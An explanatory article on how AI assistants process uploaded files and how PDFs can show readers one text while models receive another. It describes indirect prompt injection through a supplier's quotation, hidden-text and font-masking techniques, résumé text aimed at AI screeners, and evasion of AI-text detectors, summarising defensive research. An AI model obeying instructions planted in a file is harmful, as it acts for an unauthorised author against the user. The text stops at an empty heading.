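# File uploads in AI assistants: how documents reach the model and what can go wrong

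## What does file upload add to a chat assistant?

File upload lets a person attach a document to a conversation with an AI assistant and ask about its contents. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a product that combines a language model with a chat or agent interface and the software around the model. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, people can attach Word files, PDFs, spreadsheets, slides, saved emails and program code, and some paying customers can add audio recordings. OpenAI suggests using uploads to summarise a research paper, compare two documents or count the spreadsheet rows that share an attribute.

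Suppose a supplier emails a six-page PDF quotation to an employee in a purchasing department. She attaches it to a chat and asks the assistant to summarise it and give her the total price. Before the model can use the PDF, software that she never sees turns it into text, images or program input. All of that software together is the ingestion path.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a comma. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, enlarged its model's capacity in May 2023, it equated 100,000 tokens with about 75,000 words. At that rate, the employee's request takes about 12 tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet can now analyze PDFs and images inside them* reports that Anthropic expects a PDF page to use 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, so the six-page quotation would take 9,000 to 18,000,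 roughly a thousand times as many as the request.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at one time. Everything the model is to take into account, beyond what it learned in training, has to fit inside it. This includes the user's request, the PDF, earlier messages from the same conversation, and the system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the assistant on how the model should behave. It also includes the results of tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

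User text and file text therefore end up in one sequence. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) uses a particularly simple one in its experiments on Office files. The sequence starts with an instruction to answer from the document alone, followed by the label DOCUMENT and the file's text, then the label QUESTION and the user's question. The labels are ordinary text, and nothing else separates the file from the question. Commercial assistants usually mark the boundaries more clearly, with special tokens that open the user's turn or a tool's result. These tokens are still part of the same sequence, and the model learns during training to treat the text on either side of them differently.

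### How the feature arrived

File uploads came to ChatGPT as part of Code Interpreter, an experimental model that could also run Python. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began offering Code Interpreter to people on a waitlist on 23 March 2023 and started extending it to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan on 6 July.

Five days later Anthropic opened claude.ai to the public in the US and the UK. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) advertised prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, enough for hundreds of pages. It did not mention uploads, but the site accepted them. Willison (2023), in *claude.ai*, reported on 12 July that he had uploaded a 34,000-token text file and received "a workable summary". A reviewer at Search Engine Journal found that Claude took five files at a time and tried it on a 31-page PDF. Pillai (2023), in *ChatGPT Plus Introduces PDF Analysis and Automatic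 Tool Switching*, reported that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could also attach PDFs and other documents by the end of October.

Google added uploads to its paid Gemini Advanced plan on 14 May 2024. *Get more done with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) tied the feature to a new context window of 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, and suggested using it to find the pet policy in a rental agreement. OpenAI announced uploads for all free users on 30 May 2024, according to *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier* (Shivam, 2024). Google did the same on 20 February 2025, according to Android Central's *Gemini adds document upload and analysis for free users*, though spreadsheets and code files still required a subscription. The free version also had a much smaller window of 32,000 tokens, or around 50 pages, according to 9to5Google's *Free Gemini users can now upload, analyze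 documents*. Microsoft's Copilot already accepted files by the spring of 2025, when the company raised the limit from 5 MB to 50 MB, according to its *Release Notes* (2025).

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced Projects, which group chats and files so that every conversation in a project can use the same uploads. In October 2026 the company added audio uploads and began rolling out an iPhone camera function that combines photographed pages into one PDF. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now accepts documents of up to 512 MB and 2 million tokens each. Free users can upload three files a day, while the general limit is 80 files every three hours.

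### How many people use it

The most direct figure comes from a poll that Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI in early March 2026. Of 2,021 US adults, 1,032 had used an AI service in the previous week, and 41% of those had at some point uploaded a file, image or document for the AI to analyse. That is about one US adult in five. The true share is probably higher, since Ipsos did not ask people who had gone that week without AI, but the figure includes photographs as well as documents. On a separate question, which left out photographs but included web pages, 41% had used AI to summarise or analyse a long document or webpage. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos recruits its panel from a sample of postal addresses, which reduces the self-selection that affects many online polls.

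Li reports that 40% of US workers who use chatbots on the job have had them summarise information from documents. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Workers’ experience with AI chatbots in their jobs* (2025), where the wording was "documents or meetings", so some of those workers may only have summarised a meeting. Pew also found that 69% of workers did not use chatbots at work, so the 40% amounts to about one in eight of all workers.

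Workplace use has grown since then. Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% did so daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). In July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. Among those whose work includes reading documents, 39% used AI for it, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). This is close to Pew's 40% but represents many more people, because it is a share of everyone who reads documents at work, whether or not they use a chatbot. It still doesn't measure uploads, since a worker may paste text or use an assistant built into the word processor.

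Across all ten tasks in the July survey, workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI warns against reading this as a measure of quality, but the result suggests that when a wrong figure enters a summary through a file, the recipient will often make few changes to the summary.

### What sets a file apart from a typed message

The employee knows what is in her nine-word request, because she wrote it. She may know very little about what is in the quotation.

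Length is one reason. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that an average person needs about five hours to read 100,000 tokens, while its model needs less than a minute. At that pace, a person would need about 100 hours to read a file at ChatGPT's present limit of 2 million tokens. People also often upload a document to avoid reading it. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has AI summarise a document they would ordinarily read themselves. This is only an illustration, as Epoch AI did not collect details of particular tasks, but it fits the employee with the quotation fairly well.

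Users may also upload files they didn't write. Li treats email attachments, shared drives and online template collections as ordinary ways for a stranger's document to reach someone. When that person uploads the file, she sends the stranger's words to the assistant under her own account.

Even a careful reader may miss some of a file's contents, because many formats can hold hidden text that the file's usual application does not show. Word lets an author hide a stretch of text, Excel lets an author hide rows, columns and whole sheets, and PowerPoint skips hidden slides during a slide show. The program that prepares the file for the model may still pick up this text. Plain text and CSV files leave little room for hidden text because, as Li points out, a viewer shows the stored characters.

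Pasted text falls between typed text and an uploaded file. If the employee copies two paragraphs of the quotation into the chat box, the supplier still wrote the words, but there are fewer of them, and she sees them as she pastes them in.

### Four parties, three cases

Four parties affect the answer she gets. She is the user. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and writes its system prompt, and the model provider trains the model. OpenAI is both operator and model provider for ChatGPT, whereas the document application Notion, which Li also tested, lets its users choose among models. The fourth party is the file's author, who may never have used the assistant and may be unknown to the other three.

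A file can be faulty even when its author is honest and the user is careful. Suppose the supplier's sales clerk reused last year's quotation and covered the old delivery terms with a white box. The PDF still contains the old terms, and a program that extracts the text can output both versions. Li found some evidence of this problem in practice. A checking program flagged 5 of 193 harmless Office files, and several of the five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible area of a slide. The files came from a software project's test collection, so the proportion is weak evidence about office documents in general.

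In the second case, the author is hostile and deceives the user. The supplier places text in the PDF that the employee cannot see, hoping the summary will quote better terms than the visible pages offer. Li studied this situation with Office files, assuming an attacker who controls only the file and not the assistant's software, system prompt or model. Li argues that the danger is greatest when one person inspects the document and another acts on the output. If a manager opens and approves the PDF and the employee then works only from the summary, nobody compares the two.

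The user can also be the attacker. The employee might write a file herself to get round a rule that the operator enforces on typed requests. Or she might add a document with false figures to a collection that her colleagues search through the same assistant, where, as Li notes, it can affect the answers other people receive. The operator, the model provider or her colleagues then need protection, which affects the choice of defence. Showing users the text that the model received would help the careful employee and the deceived one, but it would not stop the malicious one, who already knows what is in her file.

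Some situations fit more than one case. Li mentions job applicants who hide text in their résumés for an AI screener to read. If a recruiter uploads the résumé, the recruiter is a deceived user. If the applicant submits it to an automated portal, the uploader and the attacker are the same person.

### Whose words count as instructions

Untrusted content is material in the model's input written by someone whom neither the user nor the operator has authorised to give instructions. The supplier's quotation is untrusted even if every figure in it is correct, because the supplier has no authority to instruct the assistant. A summary that left out the supplier's price would be useless, so the assistant must report what the quotation says without following any instructions in it. The user can also authorise a document to direct the work, as the employee does if she uploads her department's purchasing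 guidelines and asks the assistant to apply them.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the model reads so that it acts for them instead of the user. For example, the quotation could contain an instruction for AI systems to recommend this supplier over its competitors. The injection would succeed if the employee asked for a summary and the assistant recommended the supplier as instructed.

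Li separates this from a second kind of manipulation that needs no instruction. If the hidden text is just a different total, the model still summarises the quotation as the employee asked, but it uses a number she never saw. A filter that searches files for suspicious commands would miss this, because the hidden text is only a price.

Telling a visible price from a planted one requires knowing where each came from. Provenance is a record of who wrote a passage, which part of which file it came from, and how it was changed on the way. For the total in the employee's summary, a full record would include the supplier, the PDF, the page, the table, and whether the figure was visible there. A flat sequence of tokens contains none of this information unless the ingestion path adds it. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for a document's metadata, such as its author or creation date, but this is a weak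 substitute because whoever prepares a file can usually put any name in the author field.

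## What happens to a file between the upload and the answer?

After the employee attaches the supplier's quotation, the assistant's software checks the file and chooses how to process it. It converts the PDF into text, images or both. If the result is too long for the model, the software splits it, indexes the pieces and selects some of them. It then adds the text or images to the model's input along with her request, and the model writes an answer.

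Products use four main routes to get a file's contents to the model, often in combination. In text extraction, an extractor reads the file's internal structure and outputs text, all of which goes to the model. Retrieval also starts with extracted text, but the model receives only the pieces that a search finds relevant to the question. In the third route, the product turns each page into a picture and relies on the model's vision, its ability to process images. The last route uses code. The model writes a program, the assistant runs it on the file in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the model receives the output.

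### Type checks and routing

The assistant may reject a file outright. The Claude app accepts up to 20 files per chat and 500 MB per file, but no PDF longer than 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*. The Gemini app accepts up to ten files per prompt, most of them limited to 100 MB each, according to Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*. Claude's API (application programming interface), which lets developers connect their own software to the model, does not accept encrypted or password-protected PDFs, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*.

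Software can recognise a file's type from the end of its name, such as .pdf, or from a standard label called a MIME type, such as "application/pdf". OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide to the company's API, lists both for each format the API accepts.

The file's type then largely determines how the assistant processes it. The most detailed public account is OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a guide for the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations. In June 2026, that version extracted text from Word files and slides, used vision for photographs, and combined the two for PDFs attached to a chat. It ran Python through Code Interpreter for spreadsheets and CSV files.

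These rules can result in the wrong method because they depend on the file's format and not on what the user wants. OpenAI gives the example of a CSV file with ten rows of text to translate. ChatGPT Enterprise tries to translate it with a Python library, which is less accurate than letting the model translate it directly. Conversely, ChatGPT Enterprise treats a table of transactions in JSON, a text format for structured data, as ordinary text unless the user asks for Code Interpreter. A program would add up the amounts more reliably.

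Two systems can also accept the same file and handle it differently. The open-source server mistral.rs lets developers run their own models and accepts files in the same way as OpenAI's API. According to mistral.rs' *OpenAI-compatible file inputs*, the server stores PDFs and spreadsheets but does not extract their text, and the prompt contains only metadata about the file. Code tools can open the file if the developer has switched them on. Otherwise, the model would receive none of the quotation's text, even though the upload had succeeded.

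### Text and page images

A PDF made with a word processor normally stores characters and their positions on the page, which an extractor can turn into running text. A scanned PDF may contain only images of the pages, so an extractor finds no text. Optical character recognition (OCR) produces text from these images by identifying the letters in them.

A model with vision can process a scan directly. According to Google Cloud's *Document understanding*, at least some Gemini models do not use OCR on scanned PDFs by default. Google Cloud still recommends PDFs with stored text over scans, especially for text-heavy documents such as contracts.

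Page images have to become tokens too. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each square as one visual token. The number of tokens for an image is therefore

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A page image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,414 high, roughly the proportions of A4 paper, needs 36 × 51 = 1,836 tokens. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 visual tokens per image, and older ones 1,568. Claude shrinks larger images to fit.

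According to Anthropic, Claude's API converts every page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. If the employee's quotation contains a photograph of a pump next to its price, the model can use the picture as well as the words. The image and the text normally match, but someone can build a PDF in which they don't.

### Splitting, indexing and selection

Six pages of text fit easily into the context window, but for a 2,000-page procurement manual, the software may need retrieval, which begins by dividing the extracted text into chunks. By default, OpenAI's file search tool for developers makes chunks of 800 tokens, or about 600 words. Each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. The internet company Cloudflare limits the overlap to 30% in its search product, and warns developers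 that all the retrieved chunks must fit in the context window with the question and the answer.

The software then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages on similar subjects have similar embeddings. OpenAI's tool uses 256 numbers by default. When the employee asks a question, the tool computes an embedding for her query and looks for chunks with similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as directions in space. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

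Embeddings let a search for "delivery time" find a sentence such as "we dispatch within 15 working days", even though the two share no important words. Embeddings are less suited to exact strings such as part numbers, so the tool also runs a keyword search. It rewrites the user's query into a version the user may never see, splits complicated queries into several searches, and reranks the results before choosing up to 20 chunks.

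In June, ChatGPT Enterprise put up to 110,000 tokens of text extracted from uploads directly into the model's input and sent all the text to a private search index for retrieval. If one document exceeded the limit, the model received its first 110,000 tokens, plus any later chunks that a search found.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise divides text from several long documents in two steps. It first shares 55,000 tokens equally among the files, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to the text left in each. Suppose the employee uploads two contracts, one of 50,000 tokens and one of 150,000. Each gets 27,500 tokens in the first step. The shorter contract has 22,500 left and the longer one 122,500, so they get about 8,500 and 46,500 more. The model starts with about 72% of the short contract and 49% of the long one. If she asks it to compare their cancellation terms, the answer may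 depend on whether a search finds the missing clauses.

The guide still covers OpenAI's older o-series models, and OpenAI warns that the details can change without notice, so the current product may use different numbers. The guide is useful mainly as an example of how an operator can fill a limited context window.

### The code route

Neither extraction nor retrieval works well for a spreadsheet with 20,000 orders. The full table uses many tokens, and a few retrieved chunks can't give the total because they leave out most of the orders. The model can instead write a short program that adds up all 20,000 amounts and returns only the result. It may write several programs in turn, such as one to print the column names and another to calculate a total for each supplier.

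The model receives only what those programs print. If the spreadsheet's comment column marks an order as cancelled, a program that simply adds up the amounts will still include that order, so the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

OpenAI's API handles spreadsheets differently from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the API takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary and header information. This is enough to explain what a table contains, but not to calculate a total across 20,000 rows. For such calculations, OpenAI directs developers to a separate tool that runs code.

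### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ

All the providers process PDFs more fully than other file types, according to their documentation. The table compares ordinary chat uploads in ChatGPT and Claude with uploads through the OpenAI and Google APIs. Its entries for Word files and spreadsheets in ChatGPT come from the Enterprise guide.

| Product | PDFs | Word files | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
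| ChatGPT | Text and images | Text only | Python code |
| OpenAI API | Text and page images | Text only | Up to 1,000 rows per sheet, with a generated summary |
| Claude app | Text and images up to 100 pages; text only from 101 to 1,000 | Text only | Excel files require code execution |
| Gemini API | Page images and stored text | Plain text | Plain text, as for other non-PDF formats |

Google's *Document understanding* warns that charts, diagrams and formatting disappear when Gemini receives anything other than a PDF. Users of all three companies' products can preserve a chart in a Word file by exporting the file as a PDF before uploading it. OpenAI gives developers the same advice.

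In June 2026, only ChatGPT Enterprise could read images in PDFs, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*. On every other plan, ChatGPT extracted the text and discarded the images. By early December, OpenAI described text and image analysis for PDFs without any restriction by plan, so advice from June is wrong for most users.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT can read charts in a PDF attached directly to a chat, including a chat inside a project. But the images may not reach the model if the user instead saves the PDF among the project's files or as background knowledge for a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose).

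The size of the context window also varies by plan. In June, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's faster "Instant" model 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and Business, and 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise. By September, the free window had grown to 27,000 tokens and the Plus and Business window to 54,000, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a third-party summary. The slower reasoning models had at least 256,000 on paid plans. In the Gemini app, the free window was still 32,000 tokens in April, while Google listed 128,000 for its cheapest paid plan and 1 million for the two higher ones.

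These numbers are hard to convert into pages because pages vary in density and companies count tokens differently. Google's figure of 1,500 pages per million tokens works out to about 670 tokens per page, less than half of Anthropic's lowest estimate. The free Gemini window holds about 50 pages by Google's estimate but only 10 to 21 by Anthropic's. A page limit is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular document will fit.

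### The cost of a 100-page PDF

Suppose the employee asks one question about a 100-page PDF. At Anthropic's figure of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page, the text takes 150,000 to 300,000 tokens. On a recent Claude model, the page images would take at most 478,400 tokens (4,784 per page). The actual number depends on the size at which Anthropic renders PDF pages, which it does not specify. At 1,000 by 1,414 pixels per page, the images would take 183,600 tokens.

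For comparison, OpenAI's default retrieval settings give 20 chunks of 800 tokens each, or 16,000 tokens in total. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens. The following costs for one question use that price and exclude the cost of the answer and of building a search index.

| Input from the PDF | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
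| All text | 150,000–300,000 | $0.60–$1.20 |
| All text and page images, upper bound | 628,400–778,400 | $2.51–$3.11 |
| 20 retrieved chunks | 16,000 | $0.06 |

Sending the text and the largest images costs about 40 to 50 times as much as retrieval, and sending the text alone costs 9 to 19 times as much. For a million such questions, an operator would pay roughly $64,000 for the retrieved chunks, at least $600,000 for all the text, and up to $3.1 million for text and images.

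The saving comes from leaving out most of the document. With a 400-token overlap, the PDF produces around 375 to 750 chunks, and the model receives 20 of them. Those 20 chunks cover at most 5% to 11% of the text, and less if any overlap.

The difference is larger for some models because they charge more per token for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for tasks such as extraction, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. The full text of this PDF exceeds 100,000 tokens, so the operator would pay the higher rate for every token, not only those above the threshold. Sending the full text would cost 7.5 to 15 cents, compared with about a sixth of a cent for retrieval.

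Prompt caching can reduce the savings from retrieval when a user asks follow-up questions. Without caching, the model has to process the document again for every request. With it, the processed input is stored for a short time, and the provider charges less to reuse it. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store input for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. Within that time, another question about the full text costs 3 to 6 cents for the document, no more than retrieving 20 new chunks. Retrieval may therefore save little when someone asks ten questions in quick succession, but it saves a lot when they ask one a day.

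Running code can be cheaper still. Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour for code execution beyond a free monthly allowance, with a five-minute minimum that costs about 0.4 cents. The model's tokens cost extra, but a program can process a large table without putting most of it in the context window.

Cost probably explains some of the limits in consumer products. Claude's API accepts up to 600 PDF pages with images in one request to models with a 1-million-token window, and its customers pay for each token. The Claude app stops using images after 100 pages, and its subscribers pay a fixed fee, so Anthropic bears the extra expense. Anthropic does not give this as its reason, and the context window is another possible reason. If each page image used the maximum number of tokens, between 128 and 159 pages would fill a 1-million-token window.

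This pressure seems to be easing. OpenAI has extended image reading in ChatGPT beyond Enterprise, and its API now processes page images in high detail by default on GPT-5.6 and later models, where earlier models used low detail. Google prices PDFs differently. Google Cloud lists 560 tokens for PDFs at the default resolution on Gemini 3 models, presumably per page, and Google does not charge for the text it extracts. At that rate, the 100-page PDF would count as 56,000 tokens, even though the model receives both the images and the text.

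### Accidental losses

Every route can lose something from a file, even one with no malicious content. Images are the simplest case. If a colleague adds a one-page appendix to a 100-page PDF, the Claude app stops reading the charts on all 101 pages. The model may still describe a chart from its title and caption in the extracted text, and the answer may not show that the model never received the bars or lines.

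Extraction can also damage tables while preserving every word and number. Suppose the quotation has columns for item, quantity, unit price and total, and the supplier left one unit price blank. The row might come out as "Pump 4 920". The position of 920 on the page shows that it is the total for four pumps, but in the extracted text it could just as well be the price of each. The same can happen to a web page in the Gemini API, because Google discards the HTML tags that mark where rows and cells begin. A page image would keep the layout, which is one reason to send it along with the text.

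Models can also make errors when they read pages as images. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with rotated, low-quality or very small images, and that shrinking a large image can make its text less legible. A model might read a faint 8 in a scanned price as a 3. According to Google Cloud, Gemini models may invent text when they interpret handwriting, and they are imprecise at locating text or objects in PDFs. Neither company gives an error rate with these warnings, so the employee can't use them to estimate how often a digit will be wrong.

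Page numbers can also cause mistakes, because a report with a cover and a table of contents may have "1" printed on its third page. If the employee asks for the figure on page 12 and means the printed number, the model may give an accurate answer about the wrong page. Anthropic advises users to give the number that their PDF viewer shows.

Retrieval adds the risk that the right passage never reaches the model. The search may miss a clause because the question describes it in unusual terms. It may find the rule on page 20 but not the exception on page 180, or return rows from the middle of a table without the column headings. Questions with several parts are harder. According to OpenAI's Enterprise guide, GPT-series models made one search per prompt and o-series models typically made two or three. The guide suggests, for example, asking about each state's HR policies separately instead of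 all at once.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that something is absent from a file. If the employee asks whether a long contract contains a penalty for late payment and the search finds no such clause, the model might answer that there is none, even though it has seen only a few chunks of the contract. To support that answer, the software would have to give the model the whole contract or work through it section by section.

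Summaries are particularly difficult because "summarise this document" gives the search no topic to look for. With a 220,000-token document, ChatGPT Enterprise's June settings would give the model the first half and leave the second half to the search. In many reports, the conclusions and financial tables come near the end. A summary based mainly on the first half can be fluent and accurate about what it covers, so a person who hasn't read the report has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

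OpenAI says this method can work poorly for summarising very large documents and comparing several large files. It recommends summarising smaller parts separately and then asking for a summary of those summaries. Google displays a message in the Gemini app when uploads may be too large for the best results, and explains that the answer may miss details or connections. Google Cloud's developer console leaves out text beyond the token limit, although it shows the token count before the user submits the request.

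Users can ask for the exact passage behind each claim, and OpenAI provides sample instructions that request the section number, title and quoted text. This helps the employee catch a misread price if she compares the quotation with the original page. It is much less useful for finding omissions, since the model can quote the first half of a report perfectly without having received the second.

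## Can a PDF show the reader one text and the model another?

Yes, even if the file is undamaged and follows the rules of the format. A viewer draws the supplier's quotation by one method, and an extractor recovers its text by another. The employee may therefore see a total of 9,200 on the page while the assistant receives 4,200. Researchers have exploited this difference since at least 2017. The most detailed study of how it affects AI assistants is *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026). It used PDFs built around 25 mechanisms, and all seven commercial AI services it tested gave false answers because of some of them.

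### Drawing a page and recovering its text

A PDF page is mainly a list of drawing instructions. To show text, the instructions select a font, set a position and list character codes. Each code is a number that the font links to a glyph, the shape that appears on the page. A viewer can draw the glyph without identifying which letter it represents.

An extractor does need to know the letter. ISO's *Document management* (2008), the international standard for PDF 1.7, is still current after a review in 2023. One of its clauses, *Extraction of Text Content*, deals with the meaning of text "as opposed to its rendered appearance", which programs need for searching, indexing and export. As Liu and Ming describe it, an extractor tries up to three methods to turn a code into a character of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters:

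1. If the font includes a table called ToUnicode, the extractor outputs whatever character the table gives for the code.
2. Without that table, it uses the font's encoding to find the name of the glyph, such as "comma", and looks up the name in a published list.
3. If the font has no usable encoding either, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

The standard has a separate procedure for some fonts with Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. If every method fails, the standard lets the program choose any character code. Two extractors that follow the standard can therefore produce different text from the same page, especially when they fall back on the later methods.

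A PDF can also use a property called ActualText to attach replacement text to part of a page. Extractors that support this property return the replacement text instead of decoding the original characters.

Both features have ordinary uses. A typesetting program may draw the letters "ffi" as one joined glyph, and ToUnicode lets an extractor turn it back into three letters so that a search for "office" works. ActualText helps with accessibility and copying. But the standard does not require the declared text to match the glyphs. Liu and Ming blame the software that passes extracted text to a model without checking it against the page, rather than the PDF format, which is older than language models.

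Publishers can also create mismatches by accident. The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, found about 175 in a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report. The pages show "COVID", but the stored text reads "COvID" because of an error in a ToUnicode table. DAISY's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* reports that two extraction programs reproduced the error, while programs that read images of the pages got the word right. A blind person using a screen reader hears the faulty text.

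### Masked fonts before AI assistants

Markwood, Shen and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack in *PDF Mirage* (2017), almost six years before ChatGPT accepted files. They made fonts in which the code for one letter drew a different one, so a page could look normal while its stored text differed from what the reader saw. Their targets were online services that extracted text from PDFs without checking how the pages looked.

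One target was software that assigns papers to reviewers at scientific conferences by comparing vocabulary. An author could replace keywords in the stored text with words from a preferred reviewer's papers. To test this, Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the assignment system of INFOCOM, a networking conference, using 2,094 publications by 114 committee members.

They also disguised copied text from Turnitin, a plagiarism checker. A similarity score of zero would look suspicious, because even original papers share common phrases, so they left some text unmasked, aiming for a score of 5% to 15%. They then submitted five masked papers to search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed them under text that did not appear on the papers' pages. Google indexed the papers too, but the attack failed there. Xiong et al. (2025) reported success with Google as well in a later version of the work, *Content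 Subversion Against Information-Based Systems*.

The problem also affects language models because many assistants start from extracted text. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) tested malicious fonts on them. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) then gave six AI platforms PDFs whose fonts mapped the displayed characters to the wrong letters. Most of the platforms that relied on text extraction were vulnerable, while those that used OCR were not.

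### Four ways to separate the page from the text

Fonts are only one way to make the two texts differ. Liu and Ming divide their 25 mechanisms into four families: three use false declarations, eleven hide text, three change the reading order, and eight exploit extractors' guesses when a font lacks information.

A false declaration changes what the extractor outputs for text the reader can see. In the simplest example, the page shows an R, but the ToUnicode table lists it as an A. The viewer does not use the table for drawing, so the page looks unchanged. The change affects every use of that code in the font, which makes it awkward for altering a single price, but ActualText can replace one word or even one character. In the study's illustration, the page shows "SAFE" and the extractor outputs "FRAUD".

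In *Noroboto* (2026), the legal-software company Tritium reports an informal test of font-based replacement on a contract. The page named Maryland as the state whose law applied, but most of the platforms tested accepted "Delaware" from the PDF. The test shows how a plausible substitute can change a document's legal meaning without making the extracted text look damaged.

Hiding text is a more familiar method. An author can make text transparent, match its colour to the page, shrink it until it is unreadable, place it beyond the edge of the page or put it on a layer that is switched off. Many extractors still output this text because they read the drawing instructions without checking what will be visible. In one test file, the page shows the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text contains LARK-27XQ9 because the last three characters are invisible on the page. The white box over the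 supplier's old delivery terms likewise hides them from the reader but leaves them in the extracted text.

An extractor that discarded all invisible text would return nothing for many scanned documents. Scanning software often stores invisible OCR text with the image of a page so that people can search the scan.

Reading order causes trouble even when all the text is visible and every character is correct. Each piece of text in a PDF has its own position, so a program can store the pieces in any order without changing the page. Suppose the quotation contains this small table:

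| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Deposit | 500 |
| Balance | 4,300 |
| Delivery | 120 |

If the file stores the left column before the right one, an extractor that follows the file's order outputs "Deposit Balance Delivery 500 4,300 120". "Delivery" comes directly before 500, so the model may give 500 as the delivery charge. An extractor that orders text by its position on the page can avoid this mistake.

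PDFs that show the reader one text and the model another are common. The PDF Association's *What you may be missing when you search PDF documents* shows two identical-looking pages that contain the phrase "final check". One stores the words in a different order, and most search tools available at the time, including Adobe Acrobat, could not find the phrase in it.

Reading straight across the page fails for journal articles set in columns, because people read each column downwards. The well-known nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably arose partly from this mistake. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov had suggested a 1959 article as the source, in which "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found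 that GPT-3 consistently completed passages from the old articles with the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 did not. A mistranslation probably also helped the phrase spread, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Someone can also deliberately scramble the order of individual letters. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) used this method to defeat detectors of AI-written text. The page remained readable, but the detectors received jumbled characters.

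The remaining mechanisms rely on font fallback. Suppose a font has no ToUnicode table and its glyphs are misnamed, so that the shape that looks like an A is named "C", the B is named "A", and the C is named "B". The page shows ABC, but an extractor that uses the names outputs CAB. A check that only compared which letters occur in each version would find no difference.

Other font mechanisms omit information that most PDF viewers don't need. The page still looks right, but some extractors then read the character codes in pairs and output Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of an English word. An attacker has less control over this output, so these mechanisms are probably better for spoiling an answer than for planting a particular figure.

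Only one of the four families needs hidden text on the page. The other three account for 14 of the 25 mechanisms. ActualText is a borderline case because the file stores words that the viewer does not show, but as a property of a visible word rather than as a separate invisible passage. The employee could examine such a PDF at the highest magnification and see nothing wrong, and a filter that looks for transparent or tiny text would also find nothing.

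### What 16 PDF programs extracted

To find the mechanisms, Liu and Ming started with a machine-readable description of the PDF standard. They used a language model to suggest places where programs might interpret the rules differently, then turned the suggestions into 532 groups of test files. When they ran these through open-source PDF programs, 154 groups produced different pages or different text, and the extracted text differed in 72 of those. Many of these had the same cause, so they merged them and kept 25 mechanisms that reliably changed the text while the visible page stayed the same. They found no close precedent for just over half of the 25 in earlier research on PDFs.

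The researchers then made a one-page PDF for each mechanism and ran all 25 through 16 processing stacks, which are programs or chains of programs that handle PDFs. Ten of the stacks could both draw a page and extract its text. The researchers compared the text each of these ten extracted with the page it drew, so a mismatch could not result from choosing an unusually strict viewer as the reference.

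All ten tools extracted text that didn't match the pages they displayed. This happened on 9 of the 25 files with Adobe Acrobat, on 22 with Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, and on 11 to 19 with the other eight. Three ways of hiding text worked on all ten: making it transparent, making it tiny, and squeezing it until it was too narrow to read.

The 16 tests outside Acrobat's 9 include several font tests on which its text export failed altogether. Liu and Ming counted failures and missing text separately from false text, which is reasonable for a study of deception. For the employee, however, a missing price can be as harmful as a wrong one.

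The six remaining stacks only output text, and many developers use them to prepare documents for language models. Each produced false text on 10 to 20 of the 25 files. LlamaParse, a tool made for this purpose, had the lowest count, although it also returned nothing for some difficult fonts. PyPDF, a widely used Python library, had the highest. PyPDF and PDFMiner, another common library, both output the hidden text from all eleven files that contained any. Neither checks whether a person could see the text.

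### What seven AI services answered

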